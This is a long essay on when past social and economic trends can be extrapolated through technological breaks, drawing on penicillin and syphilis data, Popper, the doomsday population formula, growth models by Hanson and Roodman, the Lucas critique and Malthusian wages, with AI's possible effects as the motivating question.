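# When social trends can be extrapolated through a technological discontinuity

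## What extrapolating through a technological break means

People who forecast what a new technology will do to society mostly use one of two methods. They take a series such as employment or life expectancy and extend its past trend, or they collect earlier technologies that look comparable and count how often some outcome followed. Both methods rely on the future resembling the past in the respects that matter for the forecast. A sudden leap in technology makes that doubtful, so people argue over how much they can learn from the past about industrialization, the printing press, nuclear weapons and now artificial intelligence (AI).

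People often argue either that no earlier technology caused lasting mass unemployment, so AI will not either, or that AI is different, so history is no guide to its effects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) presents a broader version of both arguments. The case for continuity is that writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet all caused upheaval, and societies eventually built institutions that could handle it. The case for rupture is that AI systems might improve themselves in a feedback loop, after which familiar trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete. Makrehchi accepts part of each, expecting AI's typical effects to be governable but allowing that its extreme risks may be unprecedented.

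Anyone who makes the first argument assumes that AI resembles earlier machines in whatever respect kept people employed, and that whatever created new work after those machines will continue to do so. They also infer that because lasting mass unemployment has never followed a major technology, the probability that it will is zero. Even if every major technology had a one in ten chance of causing it, ten in a row would pass without it about 35 percent of the time.

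The second argument, that history is no guide because AI is different, assumes that the difference in the technology carries through to everything else that determines the outcome, including wages, laws, how fast firms reorganize and what people want to buy. Some of these may change a great deal and others hardly at all. Judging AI to be different also means comparing it with past technologies, so anyone who makes this argument is already using history.

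### The basic terms

A social trend is a sustained direction, or a stable level, in some measure of how people live, such as population or the frequency of war. Trend extrapolation assumes that the past direction will continue. Suppose a country's life expectancy was 70 years in 2000 and 74 in 2020. It rose by 0.2 years per year, so a forecaster extrapolating in 2020 would predict 76 for 2030. A no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest value will persist, gives 74. Both forecasts have a horizon of ten years, which is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about.

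A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases counted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster lists 20 machines that took over much of the work in some industry and finds that regional unemployment was still higher a decade later in 3 of the cases, a base rate of 15 percent. If she keeps only general-purpose technologies, those that spread across most of the economy as steam and electricity did, she might have 5 cases left, 2 of them with higher unemployment, and the base rate becomes 40 percent. The rate changed only because she chose a different reference class. Forecasters call reasoning from base rates the outside view. The inside view starts from the particulars of the case at hand, such as what a given AI system can and cannot do in an office.

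A technological discontinuity is a jump in what a technology can do that is far larger than its earlier rate of progress would have produced. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures such jumps in years in its collection of case studies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

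A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series, so that a rule fitted to the earlier data no longer fits. It can cause large forecast errors even if the series never jumps sharply in a single year. Suppose deaths from a disease stand at 100 per million and have been falling by 1 a year, and then start falling by 3 a year. Ten years later, the old rule gives 90 deaths per million, but the true figure is 70. The first year of the faster decline brings three years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of only two years on the AI Impacts scale.

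### A jump in the technology and a bend in the series

A jump in a technology and a bend in the social trend that people care about are separate events, and either can happen without the other. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but that figure doesn't measure how often countries went to war afterwards. Shortly after the printing press was invented, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, which is a clear bend. Book prices also fell steeply, but the earlier price record is too ambiguous for AI Impacts to tell whether the fall was a discontinuity.

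US syphilis deaths showed no large break from trend when penicillin arrived, even though it quickly became the preferred treatment for the disease. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American manufacturers were mass-producing it by 1944. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) examined US data from 1916 to 2015 and found no discontinuity in syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress. The largest departure from trend was a drop worth five years of progress around 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people.

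So something else was already reducing deaths. The only other possible cause AI Impacts could name was a national control campaign that US Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938, with public education, blood tests and a network of clinics. AI Impacts found the timing strange and said it might have misunderstood part of the situation. Reported cases show a similar pattern. They fell by around 80 percent over fifteen years, but the biggest single change, in 1944, amounted to only four years of progress. The result for cases is weak because the data start in 1941, leaving only three years of earlier trend for comparison.

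AI Impacts tested for jumps, so its finding doesn't rule out a steeper slope, like the one in the invented series above. It says penicillin probably made "quick but not abrupt" progress. A forecaster in 1940 would have been wrong to expect a sudden collapse in deaths, but the finding doesn't show that extending the earlier trend would have been accurate.

Penicillin also may not have been a technological discontinuity. The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, against 85 percent for penicillin in an early American figure (the two may not measure the same thing). But perhaps only a quarter of patients completed the older course, which took about a year and had serious toxic effects. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish, so it was much easier on patients. Salvarsan, the first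 arsenic drug, had been a comparable improvement in 1910 over mercury, which poisoned many of the people who took it. Treatment was therefore already improving fast, and AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin did not depart from that trend by much.

Penicillin therefore shows how a drug that people remember as a revolution can arrive during a decline with several causes and leave no visible step in the series. It is a poor example of a clean jump that did not change society.

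The trend in syphilis cases later changed in ways that no change in treatment can explain. The United States had about 205,000 cases in 2022, a 72-year high, according to The Fuller Project's *‘We’re waving our white flag’*, although penicillin still cures the disease when doctors catch it early. The Fuller Project blames cuts to public health funding and a shortage of maternity care for the surge among pregnant women and babies. But *The US syphilis rate has hit a near 75-year high* (Stobbe, 2024) reports that federal health officials could not say why syphilis rose 9 percent in 2022 while gonorrhea fell 9 percent.

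An earlier rise in syphilis does have a candidate cause, a drug treatment for a different disease. Beheshti and colleagues, in a 2026 article that the medical news service epocrates summarized, estimate that there would have been 81 percent fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008 without HAART, the drug combination that made HIV survivable. People with HIV lived longer, and sexual behavior changed once the virus was less deadly. Someone forecasting syphilis in 1995 by studying syphilis treatments would have had no reason to consider HIV drugs.

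### Laws, trends and conditions

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard account of why a regular past does not by itself justify a forecast. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he argued against the belief that social science can find laws of history and use them to predict where society is going. Popper thought people who believed this had confused laws with trends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a law is universal in form, whereas a statement of a trend reports what happened in one place over one period.

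Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, much of which is extracts from Popper, includes his example of a breaking thread. The prediction that the thread will break follows from a law and a set of conditions. The law is that every thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound, and the conditions are that this thread has that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. With a trend, people usually have only the observed regularity, without the law or the conditions. A trend lasts as long as the conditions behind it last, and those are easy to overlook because they have been there all along. Popper's example was Marx's trend toward an accumulation of the means of production, which one would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear.

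Trends can still be useful for forecasting, and Popper thought so too. He imagined astronomers finding that all the planets were slowly approaching the sun. If a thin gas between the planets explained the drift, and there was reason to think the gas would stay, the astronomers could forecast from the trend about as safely as from a law. He objected to extrapolating a trend with no idea what sustained it. He also pointed out that astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that society is neither.

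The conditions behind a social trend include what people believe, and forecasts can change those beliefs. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. When policy changes, people no longer behave as they did in the old data.

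Popper's second argument bears more directly on technology. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. It follows that there can be no theory of historical development of the kind that physics has for matter, and that the historicist's whole aim is mistaken. The crucial premise is that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who concluded from population growth and finite resources that mass starvation was coming, but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

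Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this argument is too broad. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then by definition nobody has it now, but people can still predict some things about the future, including some things about future knowledge. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

This reply seems right against the claim that history is logically unpredictable, but it is less effective against the narrower claim Popper needed, because he had limited the argument himself. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes the relevant part of Popper's preface. There, the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and it still allows forecasts of what will happen under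 stated conditions (for example, "if this tax falls, investment will rise"). The more an outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has made, the less useful a past trend is for predicting it, and outcomes after a technological discontinuity often depend on such discoveries.

Both opening arguments now look weaker. Inferring from past employment that AI cannot cause mass unemployment means treating a trend as a law. People who conclude that history is no guide recognize that the trend is not a law, but they ignore what is known about the conditions it depends on.

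### Why forecasters extrapolate anyway

Extrapolations succeed mostly because conditions tend to change slowly compared with the forecast horizon. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a critical study of Marxist thought, accepts Popper's distinction between laws and trends but still allows that a demographer who assumes stable causes of births and deaths may forecast population well in the near future. Over a longer span, the causes the demographer left out begin to matter. Marx had the same problem even though he reasoned from supposed laws. He expected labor-saving machinery to steadily increase the number of unemployed, and Jordan attributes the failure of that forecast to factors Marx had omitted or misjudged.

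A long series may also reflect the effects of earlier inventions. Older drugs and public campaigns were already reducing American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, so a forecast extrapolated from the trend in 1940 would have partly accounted for the effects of new treatments. A trend that has continued through several new technologies is some evidence of how society will absorb the next one, but it is weaker evidence if the next one is much larger or acts on different causes.

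Recognizing a break also requires a trend line to compare it with. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by the distance between what happened and what extrapolation would have given. It also uses the frequency of past jumps as a starting point for expectations about AI, to be adjusted as evidence about AI comes in. This is a sensible way to use a base rate that nobody fully trusts. A planner who refuses to extrapolate still has to decide how many schools to build, and will usually assume no change or trust an untested story about the future.

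Whether the extrapolation is any good depends on the answers to a series of questions, which a forecaster can take in roughly this order:

1. Which measure is the forecast about, over what span of history, and what curve fits it?
2. What keeps the trend going, and does the new technology act on those causes?
3. Which earlier technologies are fair precedents, and how often did trends break after them?
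4. If the event is rare, as war between nuclear powers is, how much can a long quiet period show?
5. How accurate have experts and simple rules been over a few years?
6. How accurate have forecasts been when people made them decades ahead?
7. Has a break already begun, and how would anyone tell?
8. How should the chance that the trend continues and the chance that it breaks go into a single forecast?
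9. What do the answers imply for claims about AI and jobs, economic growth and danger?

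## Choosing the measure, the span of history and the curve

Anyone extending the trend in economic growth has to decide what to measure, how far back to start and what sort of curve to draw. Researchers who chose differently have reached very different forecasts, though each continues a past trend. Someone who looks at income per person in rich countries over the last two centuries will expect the world economy to settle into growth of perhaps 2.5 percent a year, while another who looks at total world output since prehistory might instead expect a jump to an economy that doubles every few weeks, or output that becomes infinite around 2047.

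### Steady growth

The economist Charles Jones notes that US income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since about 1870, doubling every 35 years. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts in 1820 and gets 1.7 percent. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without changing the average rate much. A forecaster who thinks AI will be one more technology of this kind therefore has a strong reason to expect growth of roughly 2 percent again.

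American growth has been steady in income per person, but not in total output. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, by Roodman's figures. If income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year in both decades, growth in total output fell by almost half, from about 4.6 percent to 2.4 percent. The record also comes from a country near the technological frontier for most of the period. Countries that were catching up, such as Japan, grew much faster for a while and then slowed.

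People also disagree about the curve. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, grows by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Suppose productivity starts at 100. After ten years, adding 2 a year gives 120 and adding 2 percent a year gives 122, a difference too small to detect in real data. After fifty years they give 200 and 269. By then the growth rate on Philippon's curve has fallen to 1 percent, even though people are inventing as much as ever.

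Income per head rises when productivity grows, but also when each worker gets more machines, so Jones and Philippon could both be right about the past. But a forecaster looking fifty years ahead has to choose between them, and a good fit to a few decades of data isn't enough to decide which to use.

### Hanson's growth modes

Over a much longer span, growth has not been constant. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a model to estimates of world output going back to two million BC. It treats history as a sequence of "modes", periods in which output grows at a constant rate until a much faster mode takes over. For most of that time, the output figures are effectively population figures, because people lived close to subsistence and extra output mostly fed extra people.

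| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 155 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. The two figures differ because the model allows transitions to be gradual as well as sharp. In the best fit, farming replaced hunting quickly, but the transition to industry has been gradual, and industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. The growth rate observed around 2000 was therefore a mixture of the industrial rate and the slower rate of the older economy.

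Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes had been faster than their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. To date the next transition, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings as earlier modes had. Depending on which earlier mode he used and how he counted the doublings, the transition was due in 1976 or 1996, which had already passed, or in 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

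In this May 2000 version, Hanson wrote that anyone who accepts the premises will find it hard to avoid expecting a dramatic change within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he was more cautious and wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

The cautious wording seems right, because the history contains just two transitions between kinds of economy. The third speed-up comes from comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years and are not economic output. The model also implied that doubling times would shorten from 15 years toward 6.3, but Roodman's figures show world output taking 19 years to double after 2000.

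Even if Hanson's numbers are wrong, the idea of growth modes would change what a forecaster expects. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that a forecaster who believes in modes should expect slower growth for now than one who believes in a single, continuously accelerating curve, but should also expect some chance of a sudden change later.

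### The doomsday formula

The best-known accelerating curve tracks population. In the *Science* paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

They began with ordinary exponential growth, in which each person adds the same number of people per year on average, however many people there are. For fruit flies in a milk bottle this is too optimistic, because crowding slows growth. The authors suggested that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so the growth rate might rise with the number of people. They let the rate depend on some power of the population, fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

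N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population in year t. The typical error was about 7 percent.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 34 years, the following ones take 17, 8.5, 4.25 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 68 years, roughly the time from 1960 to the predicted date. Exponential growth also has no upper limit, but the population stays finite at every date.

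The formula is easy to check against United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Yearly growth the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 3.6% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 6.2% |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 53% |

In 1975 the formula's estimate was about 12 percent too low, because the population had been growing even faster than the doomsday curve. By 1999 the estimate was 9 percent too high, by 2011 more than 60 percent too high, and by 2025 nearly twelve times the actual population.

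The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the projections had been fairly accurate from the 1960s through the 1980s. He dates the start of the problem to about 1993. The totals were fairly accurate until then, but the formula also requires the growth rate to rise every year. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s and birth rates then began to fall, so the formula's rule failed decades before the totals looked wrong. The actual population started above the curve, grew more slowly than the curve from about the 1970s on, and crossed it in the mid-1990s. Some of the accuracy around 1990 therefore arose only because the two lines were about to cross. Someone tracking the growth rate would have noticed the structural break much earlier than someone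 tracking the number of people.

### What people wrote when the date arrived

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032, so the predicted period is not over. But even with the date moved to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, which is far too many.

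Von Foerster and colleagues also joked in the paper that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and that, regrettably, people sent into space to relieve the crowding could not have a re-entry permit. Their serious proposal was a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding the population constant, which would have required cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

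Luis Rocha, who discussed the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster, thinks that treating it as a failed prediction misunderstands it (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). He says von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to assume a system's rules will stay fixed, and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. This reading fits the doomsday part of the paper. But von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that technology had kept up with population for over 100 generations and that they were confident it would do so for at least three more. They seem to have seriously meant the curve to describe what would happen if people did not change their behavior.

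The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Von Foerster and his co-authors had thought a cut of about that size would be extraordinarily difficult to achieve. Cohen's criticism in Gibbs is that von Foerster "didn’t allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Von Foerster's paper did discuss smaller families as a policy, but its formula did not account for them, so anybody who used the formula as an unconditional forecast was assuming that families would stay large.

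### Roodman's statistical version

Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the accelerating curve, applying it to total world output instead of population. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and resembles the doomsday formula if B is 1. Any value above 0 eventually sends output to infinity. In the simplest version of the equation, the time until that happens is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a similar curve and gets about 200 years for an economy growing by 1 percent a year.

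Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as noise. Roodman added random shocks at every moment, each affecting all later growth, so an epidemic might delay an invention by centuries. The model gives a range of possible histories with a probability for each, and in principle, fitting it to the data could have shown that an explosion in growth might never come.

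Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. In his model, starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This probability assumes that the model is correct, so it is almost no guide to how confident anyone should be.

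The projection depends on the choice of measure, span of history and curve. Starting the series a million years ago and using yearly data after 1950 puts the explosion in 2060. Keeping the long series but using one figure per decade after 1950 puts it in 2041. When Roodman fitted the same model to world population, the median explosion moved to 2175. Fitted to output per person, the model fails completely, because simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC typically explode by 6600 BC. Roodman has reasons for thinking the model suits total output better than the other measures, but someone without a view about that would find the results very hard to use.

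Roodman thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate sharply, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics. He also questions how much we can infer from the record of steady growth, because standard growth theory produces steady growth only if the economist assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If technology, capital and population all depend on output, the model usually produces acceleration or decline. It's odd to treat steady growth as the safe default when nobody has a simple explanation for it, though a pattern can be real before anyone can explain it.

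### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little support in the data for curves like these. He examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of agriculture until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted an accelerating curve to the population data up to 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no acceleration before industrialization.

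Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that this could have been a one-off change from one kind of economy to another, and that this explanation fits the evidence at least as well as a noisy acceleration that had been under way for ten thousand years. He claims only that the two are about equally plausible. If the change was a one-off, it gives no particular reason to expect another.

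An error of about a factor of two in the estimated world population for AD 1 could create or remove the evidence that population growth accelerated, as a calculation by a commenter on Garfinkel's post illustrates. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the factor is about 100, which is quite believable.

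Roodman had tried to allow for bad data. He raised all the early output figures together by a generous margin, then lowered them, and the median date for the explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test covers the case where historians are wrong in the same direction throughout, but not the errors that worry Garfinkel, where estimates are too high in one century and too low in another.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether growth was proportional to size, when any positive exponent is enough to produce an explosion. He accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. But he didn't find this especially reassuring, because Hanson had extrapolated from episodes and got doubling times of weeks.

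Garfinkel seems right that we can't tell from the data before about 1500 whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped late. Holden Karnofsky has relied on accelerating growth in arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he still considers acceleration a reasonable fit to the data, but calls the fit ambiguous. If we can't distinguish the two patterns, a forecaster can't argue that a growth explosion would simply continue the historical trend. The forecaster can still make Roodman's weaker claim that growth rates have changed enormously before and that two centuries of steady growth are a short part of the record.

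### Checking a curve before using it

A forecaster can test a curve by fitting it to one period and seeing how well it predicts the next. Hanson did this with data up to 1900. A simpler version of his model, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted that world output would grow by a factor of 35 during the twentieth century. The actual factor was 37. The version he preferred predicted only 22, because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. A forecaster in 1900 would not have known which version to trust, which makes the simpler version's accuracy less impressive. The preferred version did estimate nearly the same doubling time for the industrial mode as it had with the full data, and Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates.

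Roodman ran a stricter test by refitting his model before each observation with only earlier data. In the first century of the Industrial Revolution, output was higher than the model predicted, and since 1960 it has been lower. His other results suggest that the date of the explosion is receding. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median predicted year was 2031. Another 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. In the simplest version of his equation, output would already have to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year to reach infinity in 28 years, but it grew by less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

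A good fit also means little until someone has tried other curves. The doomsday formula fitted two thousand years of data to within about 7 percent. Hanson fitted a curve of the same type to output and found that it had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. His sequence of modes had an error of under 2 percent, but it has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a simple accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better even if it's wrong.

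In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted population from 10,000 BC to 2023, and his result falls between the rival accounts. Growth was exponential at first, sped up gradually, and followed a doomsday curve only from about 1700. It has departed from that curve this century, and his new curve peaks around 2030, where the old one went to infinity. He chose the new shape after the departure was visible, so the fit is weak evidence for the peak, but people will be able to check it within a few years.

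Extending a curve to its limit can show that it leaves something out. Von Foerster and colleagues extended their population curve backward and found the first human living about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. In Hanson's next growth mode, the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years than it has since two million BC. Even 2 percent growth, continued for a thousand years, multiplies income by about 400 million. Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production depletes to a version of his model. The long early history looked much the same, but output then collapsed to zero instead of exploding.

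An absurd limit shows that a curve must fail eventually, but not when, and the curve may be useful for a long time before then. The formula's prediction of an infinite population in 2026 was a good reason in 1960 to reject it for that year, but a poor one to reject it for 1975, when its estimate was only 12 percent too low.

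## Finding what keeps the trend going

Von Foerster's population formula failed because it depended on people continuing to have large families, and no one could have predicted this failure from how closely the formula fit past data. To foresee such a failure, a forecaster has to find out what has been producing the trend and ask whether the new technology will change that cause.

An extrapolation should therefore be about as reliable as the causes that keep the trend going. But some trends have continued even after their causes changed completely, and some experts who studied the causes closely made worse forecasts than they would have by just extending the trend line.

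### The Lucas critique

Economists have an exact version of this idea. By the early 1970s, their large statistical models were good at forecasting the next few quarters, and people also used them to compare the long-run effects of different policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that accurate short-term forecasts gave no reason to trust the policy comparisons. His argument has four steps:

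1. The models consist of rules estimated from past data, such as how much households spend out of extra income or how much firms invest when taxes fall.
2. These rules describe people's decisions, which depended on what they expected, such as whether a raise would last.
3. A new policy changes what people should expect.
4. People then decide differently, so the rules change at the very moment when the forecaster needs them to stay the same.

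One of Lucas's examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms produce 0.5 percent more than normal for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own product. Inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, and firms expect 2 percent. An economist looking at the data finds that

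extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

and advises the government that keeping inflation at 4 percent will raise output by 1 percent permanently. The government tries it. After a while firms expect 4 percent, and output returns to normal. The formula is now

extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − 4)

The 2 was the inflation rate that firms expected, but the economist had mistaken it for a fixed feature of the economy. More data from the earlier period would not have helped, because the formula already fitted that period perfectly.

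Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas calculated how much an investment tax credit would increase the amount of capital that firms want. If the credit comes and goes often, firms hurry to buy machines while it lasts, and introducing it has about seven times the effect of a credit they believe is permanent. The leading estimates at the time assumed that firms treated every tax change as permanent.

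Lucas also explained why the short-term forecasts were still good. Forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and adjusted the constants when recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. This kept the models close to an economy that was changing slowly. But if the rules drift, uncertainty about them builds up, and a model with small errors next quarter can have unlimited errors in the long run. A good record of short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model's long-term forecasts will be accurate.

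### From policy to technology

Lucas was writing about policy and mentioned technological change only in a footnote, where he guessed that its effects on production looked like random drift. His reasoning also applies to technology, and in some ways the problem is worse there.

In the example, the change of policy altered what firms expected but left their reaction to surprises at 0.5. A new technology could change that reaction. If every firm could see the general price level each morning, none would mistake general inflation for demand for its own product, and surprise inflation would no longer affect output. Technology can also change relationships that never depended on expectations, such as how much food an acre of land produces.

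Lucas thought people's responses to a policy might be predictable if the government announced a clear rule and everyone understood it. But he thought it might be impossible to work out what firms had believed about the American tax credit of 1962, because the credit was so new. With a new technology, there is often no rule to announce and no experience to learn from.

The critique doesn't imply that every relationship changes, though. A forecaster can ask which of the relationships behind a forecast the technology affects, and keep using the rest to forecast what happens after the discontinuity.

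### How the Malthusian economy worked

Wages in England before industrialization are a good test, because economists have a fairly clear account of what kept them flat. It comes from Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In a Malthusian economy, population growth lowers wages, because each extra worker on a fixed amount of land adds less output. Low wages then slow population growth because more people die, which Malthus called the positive check, and because people marry later or not at all and have fewer children, which is the main form of the preventive check.

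These forces return wages to the level at which births equal deaths. Suppose someone invents a better plough. Incomes rise at first, births exceed deaths, and the population grows until income per worker is back where it started, as *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains. The only lasting effect is a larger population. The Black Death also raised wages, by killing so many people, but they fell again as the population recovered. A forecaster who expected no lasting change in wages could therefore have been right through many inventions.

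Measuring how strongly population affected wages is difficult. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated it for England between 1250 and 1870. In a simple version of the relationship, which Bouscasse and colleagues give in slides about the work,

wage = constant × productivity × (land / workers)^α

where α measures how much land matters. If α is one half, doubling the number of workers lowers the wage by 29 percent. But higher productivity raises wages and also leads to a larger population, so large populations and decent wages can appear together and hide the harm. Bouscasse and colleagues dealt with this by modeling population and wages jointly. Plague is useful here because it changes the number of workers without improving anyone's farming methods.

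Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. They also found that population affected wages only weakly, so wages could differ from the Malthusian level for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution.

### How it ended

In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills estimated how fast England's population could grow without lowering wages. The limit was 0.4 percent a year before 1760 and 1.5 percent later. The equation above shows how moderate changes in α and productivity growth could produce this rise. Wages stay constant when productivity growth equals α times population growth. If α is one half and productivity grows by 0.2 percent a year, the population can grow by 0.4 percent. If α falls to one third and productivity growth rises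 to 0.5 percent, the limit is 1.5 percent. These values of α are only illustrative.

England's population grew by about 0.5 percent a year from 1741 to 1771 and by more than 1 percent a year from 1771 to 1811. The later rate was more than twice the old limit but below the new one. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, and less of it to faster productivity growth.

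Falling birth rates later removed another part of the mechanism. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly, and birth rates fall afterwards. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that this has happened in almost every society as it became richer and better educated. Malthus had expected people to have more children as their incomes rose. Once they had fewer, population growth no longer cancelled the gain in wages.

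Part of the mechanism may have stopped working much earlier. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, found no positive check in the English data and a preventive check that broke down in the mid-seventeenth century. Yet wages showed no trend until the end of the eighteenth century. If this is right, wages continued to look Malthusian for more than a century after the checks had gone, and it is unclear what held them down.

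### What an observer could have seen in 1798

Malthus thought that people's tendency to outgrow their food supply was a law of nature "which we can have no reason to expect will change" (quoted in Macfarlane 2002). Centuries of flat wages supported his view. But as Devereaux points out, Malthus was generalizing from unusually fast population growth at the start of a transition that each society has gone through only once.

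England's population had been growing for half a century, and the growth had sped up without wages collapsing, which was some evidence of a change. But Britain held its first census only in 1801, and productivity growth of a fifth of a percent a year was too slow for anyone to notice. Food crises in the 1790s also made it look as if the population was about to reach the old limit. There was no evidence yet of the fall in birth rates, because it had not begun.

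An observer who understood the mechanism could still have forecast that wages would stay near their existing level as long as most output depended on land and higher incomes led to larger families. People could then have watched for changes in those two conditions. The unconditional forecast that wages would stay flat looked right for several more decades, because wages stagnated into the early nineteenth century, so anyone checking only wages would have learned of the break very late.

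Devereaux objects more broadly that societies rarely reached their population limit, because new techniques, plagues or invasions usually came first. World population grew more or less continuously after farming began. People could also get more pottery, metal tools or clean water while their wages in grain stayed the same. This is a good argument against the claim that no pre-industrial society could improve its living standards, and it fits the weak effect of population that Bouscasse and colleagues found. It matters less if the goal is only to forecast wages.

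### Why record life expectancy kept rising

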